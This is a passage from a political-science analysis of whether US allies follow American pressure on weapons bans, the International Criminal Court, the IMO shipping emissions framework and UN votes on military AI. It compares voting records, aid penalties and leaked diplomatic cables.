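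Withdrawing would also have been politically harder than staying out. A government that had ratified after a parliamentary vote would have had to explain publicly why it was reversing itself at the request of a nuclear-armed state, while a government that stays out can blame a crowded legislative calendar. The letter also arrived a few weeks before an American presidential election, so governments could reasonably wait to see whether the next administration would care as much.

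Some of the states that joined the nuclear ban did depend on the United States in other ways. Palau has no army, and a treaty makes the United States responsible for its defence. Palau had ratified the ban in 2018 and did not withdraw. Honduras hosts American troops at the Soto Cano air base and had voted with the United States on Jerusalem in 2017, yet it provided the fiftieth ratification. It probably did not receive the letter, since it had not yet ratified, but it almost certainly knew the American position.

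New Zealand ratified the nuclear ban in 2018. The United States could not threaten to withdraw its defence commitment, because it had already suspended that commitment in 1986 in response to New Zealand's ban on nuclear-armed ships in its ports. This may have made joining easier, but New Zealand had long opposed nuclear weapons and might have joined anyway.

These examples do not show that the United States was powerless over the 47 governments, since it could have threatened Honduras's aid or Palau's budget. It seems to have decided that the treaty was not worth such a threat, or that a letter was enough to record its objections.

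### Allies join the mine and cluster munition bans

The United States took part in the final negotiations on the mine ban, in Oslo in September 1997. It asked for an exemption for Korea, where mines help defend the border with the North, and for a nine-year delay before some obligations applied. It also wanted to keep anti-personnel mines that protect anti-tank mines and to be able to withdraw from the treaty in wartime. The conference could adopt a text by a two-thirds majority, so the United States had no veto. It did not get these changes and declined to sign.

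Every NATO member except the United States and Turkey signed the mine ban that December, fourteen of the sixteen. Turkey joined in 2003, and when Poland ratified in 2012, the United States became the only NATO member outside the treaty. Japan and Australia also joined. South Korea did not, but it had its own reasons for wanting mines on its border, so its decision is not clear evidence of American influence.

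The United States also made it easier for its allies to sign the mine ban. In 1998 President Clinton announced that the country would join by 2006 if it could find suitable alternatives to mines. Allies could therefore sign expecting the United States to follow. President Bush abandoned the goal in 2004, but by then most allies had joined.

Norway started the negotiations on cluster munitions in 2007. The United States did not attend, but it lobbied from outside, and an American official warned in May 2008 that the draft could prevent joint peacekeeping and disaster relief. Britain had wanted to keep some of its cluster munitions, but Prime Minister Gordon Brown gave this up on 28 May, two days before the Dublin conference adopted the text. In December, 18 of NATO's 26 members signed. The United States and seven others did not, although Slovakia joined later.

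### The clause on joint operations

An ally that bans a weapon may still have to fight alongside a country that uses it. The mine ban forbids members to "assist, encourage or induce" anyone to do what the treaty prohibits. Read strictly, this could expose an allied officer to prosecution for planning an operation in which American troops laid mines. The treaty has no exception for such operations and does not allow reservations, so Australia, Britain, Canada and others declared that merely taking part in an operation with a non-member would not count as assistance.

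For cluster munitions, the allies wrote the exception into the treaty itself. Australia, Britain, Canada, Germany and Japan were among the governments that argued for it during the negotiations. Article 21 allows members to engage in "military cooperation and operations" with non-members that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munition. They must also encourage non-members to join and do their best to discourage them from using cluster munitions.

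How much freedom this gives an ally depends on how governments interpret it. Canada's 2014 implementing law allows a Canadian commander in a combined operation to direct an activity that may involve another country's use of cluster munitions. Earl Turcotte, who had led Canada's delegation in the negotiations, resigned in protest because he thought the government's approach betrayed the treaty.

American diplomatic cables that WikiLeaks published in 2010 and 2011 show how the United States tried to use Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions. Afghanistan had signed the convention even though President Hamid Karzai had earlier assured American officials that it would not. In a December 2008 cable, the State Department instructed its embassy to ask the Afghan government to accept the American interpretation of Article 21, which was that American forces could store, transport and use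 cluster munitions on a member's territory. Many supporters of the treaty would reject this reading, since a clause about cooperation does not obviously permit a member to host banned weapons.

Another cable, from London in May 2009, records a discussion about American stocks on British territory. Britain planned to ask the United States to remove them by 2013 but would consider temporary exceptions. A British official suggested waiting to agree on exceptions until Parliament had dealt with ratification, so that ministers would not have to mention them in the debate. Britain and Norway later confirmed that the United States had removed its stocks from their territory.

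The cables show the United States trying to limit the treaty's practical effects after its allies and partners had decided to sign. When Afghanistan broke an assurance, the United States asked it to interpret the treaty favourably, even though the Afghan government depended on American troops to survive. The leaked collection does not cover every conversation, so harsher pressure may be missing from it. But the cables fit the view that the United States could accept an ally's membership as long as its own forces could operate much as before.

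### Three explanations compared

The allies' decisions could depend on whether a treaty affects the American guarantee itself, whether its text permits joint operations, or how hard the United States pressured them. The three treaties differ in all of these respects.

| | Mine ban | Cluster munition ban | Nuclear ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the American guarantee | Small, except in Korea | Small | Rejects nuclear deterrence |
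| Joint operations | No exception, but allies issued their own interpretations | Explicit exception | No exception |
| American effort | Sought exemptions during the talks | Lobbied from outside, especially on joint operations | Asked allies to vote no and stay away |
| NATO members that signed in the year it opened | 14 of 16 | 18 of 26 | 0 of 29 |

The best explanation is how each ban affects a great power's protection of its allies. An army can replace mines and cluster munitions with other weapons, and the United States can defend Germany without German help in using either. The nuclear ban forbids members from hosting nuclear weapons or encouraging anyone to use or threaten to use them, so an ally that joined would find it hard to keep asking for nuclear protection. The Philippines, Thailand and Kazakhstan could join the nuclear ban because their alliances depended less on nuclear weapons.

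Campaigners object that NATO already lets members opt out of nuclear activities. Knox lists Denmark, Norway and Spain as refusing nuclear weapons on their territory in peacetime, and Iceland and Lithuania as refusing them even in war. PAX's *Ban military preparations to use nuclear weapons*, citing NATO's staff, reports that only about 17 members provided overflight support for nuclear operations. So an ally can refuse nuclear tasks and stay in NATO.

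However, those allies still accept that others may use nuclear weapons to defend them. NATO's members agreed in 2010 that it would remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist. In September 2017, on the day the ban opened for signature, all 29 members issued a statement against it, and the alliance repeated its opposition in December 2020. NATO adopts such statements by consensus, so each ally would have to reverse its own public position to join the ban.

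The joint-operations clause probably made the cluster munition ban easier to join, since the allies worked hard to get it. But allies could join a ban without such a clause, as most of them had already done with the mine ban. A similar clause would not have solved the main problem with the nuclear ban. It could protect a Dutch officer who took part in an exercise with American forces, but the Netherlands would still be relying on a threat that the treaty prohibits. Supporters of the ban who wanted to delegitimise nuclear deterrence had little reason to accept an exception for states that depended on it.

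American pressure also matches the pattern, since the United States made its clearest request to stay out over the nuclear ban, which no NATO member joined. But the United States had most reason to press its allies when its security guarantee was at stake, which was also when they had most reason of their own to stay out. Ford (2017), then a White House official, argued in August 2017 that the United States probably had a moral duty to oppose disarmament measures that made the world less secure. Many allied governments held much the same view. Three treaties are too few to separate the effect of the American request from that of the allies' own judgement.

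The other cases suggest that requests have little effect on their own. Afghanistan signed the cluster munition ban against American wishes, and none of the nuclear ban's members withdrew when asked to in 2020. Sweden is the strongest evidence that requests do have an effect, but the reported warning concerned military cooperation that Sweden needed for its defence. A request seems to matter most when ignoring it could put the state's protection at risk.

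### Fear of an enemy and the withdrawals from the mine ban

Allies may also reject a weapons ban because they fear a neighbour and want the weapon themselves. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania all border Russia, and all five left the mine ban between December 2025 and February 2026. They said they left because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made their situation more dangerous. Lithuania had already become the first state to leave the cluster munition ban, in March 2025.

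Pressure from the United States poorly explains these withdrawals. All five states had joined the mine ban while the United States was outside it, and no public evidence shows that the United States asked them to leave. In June 2022, four months after the invasion, the Biden administration moved closer to the treaty by restricting American use of anti-personnel mines to Korea. If the five had been following American policy, this would have given them less reason to leave. But in November 2024 the United States agreed to supply Ukraine with mines, which may have made withdrawal easier to justify.

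Fear of Russia also helps explain which allies never joined the cluster munition ban. Estonia, Latvia, Poland and Romania stayed out, as did Finland, which was not yet in NATO. France, Germany and Britain, which are further from Russia, signed. Greece and Turkey, which have long feared each other, also stayed out. These NATO members were all allied to the United States, so the alliance alone cannot explain why only some of them signed.

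The nuclear ban does not divide NATO in this way. Portugal and Iceland, which Russia threatens much less directly, have stayed out just as Latvia and Poland have. Membership of a nuclear alliance explains this better than danger from a neighbour does. The United States may have influenced Portugal and Iceland, or they may value nuclear protection and solidarity with their more exposed allies.

Norway also borders Russia but decided to remain in the mine ban, so fear of Russia did not lead every ally to withdraw. That fear is also partly tied to the alliance. The governments of Poland and the Baltic states recommended withdrawal in March 2025, when President Trump's treatment of Ukraine had made many Europeans doubt American protection. A government that expects less help from its protector has more reason to want its own mines. If these doubts contributed to the withdrawals, the United States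 influenced its allies' decisions without asking them to leave.

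## Do threats of punishment keep states out of agreements?

The United States campaigned against the nuclear ban mostly by asking governments to stay out, and it named few penalties in public. It had threatened penalties much more explicitly over the International Criminal Court, which opened in 2002 and tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity.

The International Criminal Court can prosecute citizens of a non-member state for crimes committed in a member state. American officials therefore worried that US soldiers or policymakers could face trial even if the United States stayed out. President Clinton signed the court's founding treaty, the Rome Statute, at the end of 2000, but in 2002 the Bush administration told the UN that the United States would not become a party. That notice freed the United States from a signatory's duty not to undermine the treaty, according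 to the Congressional Research Service report *The International Criminal Court (ICC)* (2010).

The United States first put pressure on the UN Security Council, reportedly threatening in 2002 to veto the renewal of the peacekeeping mission in Bosnia unless American personnel received full immunity from the court. The Council agreed only to ask the court to defer for a year any cases against peacekeepers from non-member states. It extended the deferral once, to July 2004, and opposition then kept the United States from asking for another extension.

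### Article 98 and the aid laws

In its larger campaign, the United States asked countries everywhere, whether or not they were members of the court, for bilateral promises never to surrender Americans to it. It did not ask members to leave the court.

These promises relied on Article 98(2) of the Rome Statute, which Georgetown Law Library's *International Criminal Court* (2009) reproduces. Under this clause, the court may not ask a state to hand someone over if doing so would break an international agreement that requires the "consent of a sending State". For example, if Kenya had such an agreement with the United States and the court wanted an American in Kenya, Kenya could reply that it needed American permission first.

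Critics argued that a "sending State" is one that has sent someone abroad on official business, such as a soldier on a foreign base, but many of the American agreements covered all US nationals, including tourists and private contractors. As of 2010 the court had not decided whether such agreements were valid.

In August 2002 President Bush signed the American Servicemembers' Protection Act, under which court members that had not made the promise by 1 July 2003 would lose American military training, finance for buying weapons, and surplus equipment. From late 2004 the Nethercutt Amendment also barred such members from the Economic Support Fund, a programme of over 2.5 billion dollars for countries important to American foreign policy. Verso Books' *US War Crimes Immunity and the International Criminal Court* describes hundreds of leaked American cables in which diplomats combined these threats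 with offers of rewards.

The military aid law exempted NATO members and other major allies, including Australia, Egypt, Israel, Japan and South Korea. The president could also waive the penalty for any country if he thought it was in the national interest. The allies that depended most on American protection therefore never faced this threat, so the campaign is better evidence about countries that receive aid than about countries under extended deterrence.

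### Who signed, who refused and who lost aid

By May 2007, 100 governments had reportedly signed an agreement and 54 had publicly refused (Cotton and Odongo 2007, *The magnificent seven*). Two years earlier, the count was also 100 signatures but only 45 refusals (Cotton 2005, *The Power of the Weak State*), so the campaign seems to have stalled. The totals are approximate because some governments asked the United States to keep their agreements secret. The campaign group Citizens for Global Solutions could verify about 97 agreements (Foreign Policy Blogs 2008).

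Threats explain only some of these signatures. Cotton and Odongo list the position of 47 African countries, leaving out North Africa:

| | Signed | Refused | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court members (29) | 22 | 7 | 0 |
| Non-members (18) | 15 | 0 | 3 |

The aid laws penalised only court members, so the 15 non-members that signed did not risk losing aid under them. The promise also changed little for them, since a non-member normally has no duty to surrender anyone to the court. In return, the United States promised several of them, including Rwanda and Ethiopia, that it would not surrender their citizens. The non-members may have hoped for other favours or feared other penalties, but they could also have signed because the agreement suited them.

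The 22 members that signed are better evidence of pressure. They had accepted a duty to cooperate with the court and then agreed to an exception for one country's citizens. Benin is the clearest African example, because Cotton listed it among the states refusing to sign in 2005 and it had signed by 2007.

The United States carried out the threat against many of the others. Cotton and Odongo cite a July 2004 news report that put the number of punished countries at 35. A separate, later count in an early edition of a Congressional Research Service report on Latin America lists twelve countries in the region that had been denied aid, including Brazil and Mexico. Kenya lost $13 million for training and equipping troops, and Mali lost $309,000 a year.

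This was a small loss for Mali. The ban did not apply to the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American agency that gives large grants to well-governed poor countries, and in November 2006 the agency agreed to give Mali about $461 million over five years. In the decision rule for threats, the chance of punishment (p) was high because the law made the cut automatic, but the loss (L) was low.

The court also kept growing despite the penalties, from just over 60 members when its treaty took effect to 110 by March 2010. A state that joined while the aid laws were in force risked losing aid unless it also signed the American agreement. Some governments may have stayed out because of the threat without saying so, and the membership figures cannot show how many.

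### Why some states refused

Because the request went to almost every country, researchers can compare the states that signed with those that did not. Kelley (2007), in *Who Keeps International Commitments and Why?*, compared them among both members and non-members of the court. She found that American power and the threat of military sanctions led some states to sign. But many of the governments that refused spoke of the court's moral value, and those with a strong rule of law at home stressed the importance of keeping their commitment.

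Kelley applies these findings to a wider dispute about treaties. Some scholars think treaties mainly "screen" states, meaning that governments join only if they would have complied anyway. Others think membership also "constrains" states after they join. The American request can help test these views because it put members' aid at risk after they had joined. If they had joined only because membership was easy, they should then have signed the agreement the United States requested. Kelley concludes that treaties constrain as well as screen, and that some states care about norms for their own sake.

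A government may cite principle when its real reason is that it has little aid to lose. The link with the rule of law makes this less plausible as a general explanation, since governments with strong legal systems have no obvious reason to use that excuse more than others. But these countries also tend to be richer and to need American aid less. Their ministers may also have expected their own judges to strike the agreement down, in which case they were responding to a legal risk at home as much as keeping a promise abroad.

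*Dynamics of Influence in International Politics* (Nooruddin and Lockwood Payton, 2010) puts more weight on material pressure. Its dataset covers which countries signed, how quickly, and whether the United States punished those that refused. A country's power relative to the United States and its dependence on the United States helped explain the decision. Alliance and security ties appeared to matter less than scholars had believed.

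The law's exemptions may explain this last result. Japan and most NATO members could refuse to sign without losing military aid, so one would not expect an alliance to make a state more likely to sign. The finding therefore does not show that allies would ignore a threat to their protection. The two studies' findings may also be compatible, since dependence can determine which governments are able to refuse, and commitment to the court can determine which of those do.

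Cotton and Odongo looked more closely at the seven African members that refused (Kenya, Lesotho, Mali, Namibia, Niger, South Africa and Tanzania). They proposed four reasons: obligations to regional organisations, pressure from campaigners at home, a belief that the agreement would break the Rome Statute, and resentment of American interference in their sovereignty. They admit that they could only speculate without explanations from the ministers concerned.

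Membership in regional organisations does not fully explain why some states refused to sign. Mali and Niger, which refused, belonged to the West African bloc ECOWAS, but so did Ghana, Nigeria and Senegal, which signed. In southern Africa, South Africa and Namibia refused while their neighbours Botswana and Zambia signed. The legal objection does not fully explain the refusals either, since all five signatories had also ratified the Rome Statute. Domestic campaigners or courts may explain the difference better, but a study of only the states that refused cannot establish that.

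### The European Union's counter-pressure

Governments in central and eastern Europe faced demands from two sides. The United States, whose support they needed to join NATO, wanted them to sign. The European Union, which they also hoped to join, strongly supported the court.

In September 2002 the EU's governments issued "guiding principles" for agreements with the United States. These allowed agreements only for people whom a government had sent abroad, and required that suspects not escape justice. The EU expected candidate members to follow them. Romania had already signed an agreement that August. By June 2003 its ratification seemed to have stalled, and the government said it wanted to amend the text to fit the EU's principles, according to Human Rights Watch's *US Bilateral Immunity Agreements* (2003).

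Bulgaria, Croatia, Slovakia, Slovenia and the three Baltic states refused to sign the American agreement and lost military aid in July 2003. Most of them were within a year of joining both the EU and NATO. EU membership was worth far more than the lost aid, and joining NATO in 2004 would exempt them from the penalty. Albania, Bosnia and Macedonia also wanted to join the EU but signed in 2003. Their membership was years away, and the United States was central to their security.

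This fits the idea that a rival offer works best when the benefit is large and close. However, the candidates that refused were also adopting European law more broadly, and some of their governments believed in the court, so they might have resisted even without a warning from Brussels. Romania is better evidence of EU influence because it held back after signing.

### Why the United States dropped the penalties

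The aid cuts harmed the United States, which had imposed them. In March 2006 General Bantz Craddock, who commanded American forces in Latin America, told Congress that reduced contact "opens the door for competing nations" to gain influence. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, said the same month that in some cases the United States might be "shooting ourselves in the foot". Officers responsible for Africa complained that they could not train troops in countries where they wanted help against terrorism.

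Congress lifted the ban on military training in October 2006. That November President Bush waived the limits on economic aid for 14 countries, including Bolivia, Mexico and Peru, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Article 98 Agreements and Sanctions on U.S. Foreign Aid to Latin America* (2007). Congress repealed the rest of the military aid ban in January 2008. The Congressional Research Service suggests Congress may have acted to protect American interests, not because it had come to view the court more favorably.

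Governments that had refused to make the promise could now receive the military aid again without making it. Barrett argued that treaties in general face this problem when punishment also hurts the punisher. A target that can bear the loss for a few years may outlast the threat.

The United States later targeted officials of the International Criminal Court, whom it could punish without giving up a military partnership. It revoked the chief prosecutor's visa in 2019, after which Kelley noted that Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was threatening economic sanctions if the court did not change course.

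### The shipping vote of October 2025

The United States made its threats at the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, before states had taken on any obligation. The IMO's proposed Net-Zero Framework would set progressively tighter limits on emissions from marine fuel and charge ships that exceeded them. It would apply to ocean-going ships above 5,000 gross tonnes, which produce over 85 per cent of the industry's emissions, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

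On 11 April 2025 the IMO's environment committee approved the framework by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. Supporters included China, India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members. Saudi Arabia, Russia and other oil producers voted no, and several Pacific island states abstained because they thought the text too weak. The United States had withdrawn from the talks. Formal adoption, planned for October, needed two-thirds of the treaty's parties present and voting. In April, 80 per cent of the states that voted yes or no had supported the framework.

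In August four members of the Trump cabinet warned that the United States would "not hesitate to retaliate". On 10 October, a week before the decision, three of them listed possible measures against states that supported the framework. These included extra port fees, a ban on some countries' ships entering American ports, visa limits for their crews, and sanctions on officials who promoted such climate policies. American officials also raised the prospect of tariffs. Delegates later told reporters, mostly anonymously, that Americans had warned some of them about their own visas. President Trump wrote on 16 October that the United States would not stand for the "Global Green New Scam Tax on Shipping".

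The next day Saudi Arabia proposed postponing the session for a year. A procedural motion of this kind needs only a simple majority, and the committee passed it by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions.

| | For the framework, or against delay | Against the framework, or for delay | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, approval | 63 | 16 | 24 |
| October 2025, postponement | 49 | 57 | 21 |

The two votes were on different questions, and 24 more states took part in October than in April, but the totals still show that positions shifted. At least 14 states that had approved the framework in April did not vote against delaying it in October. The real number is probably higher, because some of the 49 votes against delay came from Pacific states that had abstained in April. In addition, 41 more states voted for delay than had voted against the framework. At most 24 of these could have abstained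 in April, so at least 17 had either supported the framework or not taken part.

China moved from approving the framework to supporting the delay. Greece and Cyprus, which had voted yes in April, broke with the rest of the EU by abstaining. None of the three said publicly that it had given in to a threat. Vanuatu's climate minister, Ralph Regenvanu, called the delay unacceptable given the urgency of climate change.

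### Were the threats responsible?

The timing suggests that the threats had some effect, because support fell sharply in six months and the main public change in that time was the American campaign. Small states such as Liberia, Panama and the Bahamas were also vulnerable to the threatened measures. They earn money by registering foreign-owned ships, and shipowners could register elsewhere if a flag no longer gave good access to American ports.

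However, the three governments named above had other reasons. American port fees on Chinese ships had already taken effect on 14 October under a separate policy, and China had retaliated the same day, so the threat of further fees alone was unlikely to frighten it. China also had trade talks with the United States to protect and may have wanted changes to the text. Greek owners control one of the world's largest merchant fleets, and many had criticised the framework. Threats may have been the deciding factor for the Greek government, but it could also have been acting for an important industry.

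For the oil producers, shared interests explain the result at least as well as threats do. Saudi Arabia and Russia had opposed the framework in April, before the United States listed any penalties, and both countries would be hurt by a rule that makes ships use less oil.

The American threat in October 2025 was more effective than the one before the 2017 vote on Jerusalem, although both were made to many states at once. By October 2025 the United States had raised tariffs on most of its trading partners, including allies, so governments had more reason to think it would act. The motion to delay also made it easy to comply, because a country could vote for another year's delay and still say that it supported cutting emissions. States had no such option in the 2017 vote.

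Opponents also needed fewer votes to defeat adoption than to delay it, only a little more than a third. If the 106 states that took a side on the delay had divided the same way over adoption, the framework would have had 46 per cent, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Some states that voted for delay might have voted to adopt if the motion had failed, so this figure shows how much trouble the framework was in but doesn't predict the final vote.

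### What happened when the question returned

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to stop considering the framework, according to the National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). A group of oil producers, including Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates, said the framework lacked the necessary consensus. It survived the committee's spring session unchanged, but members agreed to accept new amendments. According to MarineLink's *IMO Progresses Net Zero Framework* (2026), the International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, said many governments still could not adopt a global framework without further adjustments, and the environmental group T&E blamed American pressure and delaying tactics.

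Prospects for adopting the IMO's Net-Zero Framework looked better in September. Observers at that month's talks thought that at least two-thirds of states supported a central system for charging ships and rewarding early users of clean fuel, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). That would be enough for adoption, although states that support a general approach in a working group might not vote for the finished text. Schuler (2026), in *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*, reported that the framework had survived largely intact despite American efforts to weaken it.

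Governments also had specific objections. Liberia wanted the rules to account for whether cleaner fuels were available and affordable. Japan proposed replacing the charge with contributions that shipowners would direct themselves, but the other delegations reportedly rejected this. Another five days of talks in late November ended without an agreed text. By then several delegations were arguing that mandatory payments did not belong in the treaty at all, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

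The IMO had planned to vote on adoption on 4 December 2026, but on 30 November it gave that day to the regular committee, which pushed any adoption into 2027. On 3 December the committee was moving towards further talks on a revised proposal that reopened the emissions targets and left important parts of the charge unresolved, though its final plenary had not yet approved this outcome. In *IMO Net-Zero Framework Faces Major Overhaul as Climate Talks Stall Again*, Schuler (2026) wrote that the rules were now likely to take effect in 2029 instead of 2027 and that adoption in the original form was increasingly unlikely.

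The 2025 postponement has lasted longer than the year that states voted for. The delay gave opponents of the framework time to reopen a text that a large majority had supported, and gave hesitant governments time to ask for changes they already wanted. The 2026 talks don't clearly show which governments belong to which group, because a government that fears American port fees has good reason to say that its problem is fuel supply.

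### Ukraine and the statement on Xinjiang

On 22 June 2021 Canada read a statement to the UN Human Rights Council on behalf of more than forty countries. They expressed concern about abuses in Xinjiang, the region of western China where the government had detained large numbers of Uyghurs, and urged China to admit the UN's human rights commissioner. Ukraine signed the statement but withdrew its name on 24 June.

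Western diplomats told the Associated Press that China had threatened to block a shipment of at least 500,000 doses of Covid vaccine unless Ukraine withdrew. The diplomats were anonymous, but Ukraine's withdrawal within 48 hours of signing supports their account, because a government that had merely changed its mind about Xinjiang would be unlikely to act so quickly.

Ukraine was short of vaccine and relied partly on a Chinese manufacturer. The United States donated two million doses, but they arrived in July, too late to affect this decision. China was also Ukraine's largest trading partner, and the two governments signed an agreement on infrastructure projects on 30 June, so Ukraine may have been protecting more than the vaccine shipment. Ukraine's change of position looks like the result of Chinese influence, whether China made the exact threat the diplomats described or Ukraine guessed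 what was at risk.

### Comparing the threats

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one feature.

| | Criminal Court | Shipping framework | Xinjiang statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | For many members, after they had ratified | After approval, before adoption | After signature of a non-binding text |
| Threatened loss | Military aid and later some economic aid | Port access, fees, visas, tariffs and sanctions | At least 500,000 vaccine doses |
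| Cost to the sender | Weaker military partnerships | Higher trade costs and possible retaliation | Small |
| Protection from another power | Prospect of EU membership for candidates | No announced compensation for supporters | American vaccine, but a month later |
| Result | About 100 signatures and 54 refusals | Postponement, then renegotiation | Withdrawal within two days |

Timing mattered partly because it determined what a state had to do to give in. Ukraine's foreign ministry could take the country's name off a statement by sending Canada a message. In the shipping case, a delegate only had to vote for delay. A state that belonged to the court and accepted the American demand had to sign a new agreement that might conflict with a treaty it had already ratified, and perhaps defend that decision before its parliament or courts. Kelley's finding that some states refused to sign because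 they wanted to keep their word suggests that threats work less well once a government has made a binding commitment.

A larger threat did not always work better. American port fees and tariffs could have cost some countries far more than the value of Ukraine's half a million vaccine doses, yet 49 states voted against the delay. Each could hope that the United States would not punish so many countries at once, or would spare an important trading partner. Ukraine faced China alone, and China could carry out its threat by not shipping the doses.

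The harm to the punishing state mattered over time. The United States could carry out its threat to cut Mali's training budget, but it needed Mali's help against armed groups, and each year of punishment made that help harder to get. In the shipping case, the framework never came to a vote, so the United States did not have to impose any of the penalties it had listed, and nobody knows whether it would have kept them up for long.

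The effect of protection from another power is the hardest to judge. The EU gave candidate members a strong reason to resist the United States over the court, but Kenya and South Africa refused without any comparable incentive. In 2025 the EU supported the shipping framework and urged others to do so, but it announced no plan to compensate a country whose ships lost access to American ports. Such an offer might have kept a few votes, but it probably would not have persuaded governments that disliked the framework for their own reasons.

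The shipping talks may still provide a better test. If the United States dropped its threats but the text stayed the same, states that voted for delay out of fear should return to supporting the framework, while those with their own objections should not. If the text changed but the threats continued, the states with objections should return and the fearful ones should not. So far the United States has kept up its opposition while the other governments rewrite the text, so a vote in 2027 could pass for either reason.

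## Have allies followed the great powers on military AI?

In December 2024 the United States voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. A year later, after President Trump returned to office, it voted against the next resolution on the subject. It made the same switch on a resolution about the military use of AI in general. American allies did not choose this change, so comparing their votes before and after it is a reasonable test of whether they follow the United States.

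None of these resolutions is binding, and the ones the United States opposed required little of governments. The 2025 resolution on military AI arranged three days of informal exchanges between governments. The United States was worried about where these talks could lead. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its objection that the resolution might lead to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology".

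### The votes of 2024 and 2025

The UN General Assembly passed the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the roll call in its *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). It passed the 2025 resolution by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* names the states that voted no or abstained in 2025, so any other state either voted yes or did not vote.

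| | December 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Burundi | Yes | No |
| Israel | Abstained | No |
| Argentina | Yes | Abstained |
| Russia, Belarus, North Korea | No | No |
| China, Iran, Nicaragua, Poland, Saudi Arabia, Turkey | Abstained | Abstained |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Romania, Ukraine, Fiji, India, Syria | Abstained | Yes or did not vote |

The United States has defence treaties with the other 31 members of NATO and with Australia, Japan, the Philippines, South Korea and Thailand. In 2024, 30 of these 36 allies voted yes with the United States and six abstained. In 2025, the United States voted no, but none of the 36 did, and only Poland and Turkey abstained. If the allies had been copying the United States, more of them should have opposed or abstained in 2025 than in 2024.

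Some allies may have avoided taking a position by not voting. Sixteen states did not vote in 2025, up from nine the year before. But Belgium and the Philippines co-sponsored the draft, as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) shows.

The vote on military AI in general was even more lopsided, at 167 to 5 with 5 abstentions. Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia voted no with the United States, and Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained. No other NATO member or Asian ally of the United States voted no or abstained. Only the Netherlands and South Korea, both American allies, made general statements on the draft in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025).

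Allies could have partly supported the United States by objecting to individual paragraphs of the autonomous weapons resolution while still voting for the whole text. The United States, Russia and Iran all asked for votes on the resolution, and the Assembly voted separately on eleven of its paragraphs. No paragraph received more than 5 votes against or 15 abstentions, so few allies can have done this.

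The text changed along with the American position, which weakens the comparison. The 2024 resolution set up a meeting of the General Assembly in New York, where a majority can decide. The 2025 resolution asked the members of an older weapons convention in Geneva, where any state can block a decision, to finish their work "with a view to future negotiations". Governments near Russia that may want autonomous weapons for their own defence could have found the Geneva route safer, which might be why the Baltic states, Romania and Ukraine stopped abstaining. That does not explain why the United States moved the other way.

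The pattern held in 2026. On 29 October the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution calling for negotiations on rules for autonomous weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into ‘procedural impasse’*. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it. The committee had passed the 2025 resolution by 156 to 5 with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, so support rose even though the 2026 text was stronger. The full Assembly had begun adopting the committee's texts by 4 December, when China's foreign ministry welcomed the passage of a resolution China had submitted, according to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过* (2026). Totals in the full Assembly usually differ from the committee's by a few votes.

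These results show that allies do not automatically copy the United States. They are much weaker evidence of whether allies would resist pressure, because there is no public sign that the United States applied any. Germany and Japan voted for a recommendation that the United States could ignore, so it lost nothing from their votes.

### Argentina, Israel and Russia's allies

Argentina is the country most likely to have followed the United States. It belongs to the Rio Treaty, a 1947 defence pact for the Americas, but does not rely on American forces as Poland or Japan does. Javier Milei was president at the time of both votes, so a change of government cannot explain why Argentina voted yes and then abstained. The main change between the votes was in the American position. The US Treasury had also given Argentina a reason to be grateful in October 2025, when it agreed to support the country's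 currency with a 20-billion-dollar credit line.

Argentina has sided with the United States on much more than AI. On the day of the 2025 votes, it was the only state to join the United States and Israel in voting against a nuclear-weapon-free zone in the Middle East. In December 2026 it was one of eight states to oppose a resolution on Palestine, and Diario Huarpe's *Argentina votó contra Palestina y avaló que Israel siga con la ocupación* describes a strict alignment with the United States and Israel under Milei. If Milei's government has decided to stay close to the United States at the UN, the American reversal influenced Argentina's vote without any threat or payment. But Milei is also hostile to global regulation, so Argentina might have changed its vote anyway.

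Israel, another close partner of the United States, went from abstaining to voting against. It develops autonomous weapons and already had its own objections in 2024, when the United States voted yes. The US reversal may have mattered to Israel mainly because it made voting no less isolating. In 2024, a no vote would have put Israel alongside only Russia, Belarus and North Korea.

Most of Russia's allies did not join it in opposing the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024 and 2025. Russia's military alliance, the Collective Security Treaty Organization, has five other members, although Armenia has suspended its participation. In 2024 only Belarus voted with Russia, while Armenia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan voted yes. None of those four voted no or abstained in 2025, and Kazakhstan sponsored the draft. Even Belarus only abstained on the resolution about military AI. North Korea,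 which signed a defence treaty with Russia in 2024, voted no each time, but it often opposes disarmament texts anyway. It is also China's only treaty ally, and China abstained on autonomous weapons.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

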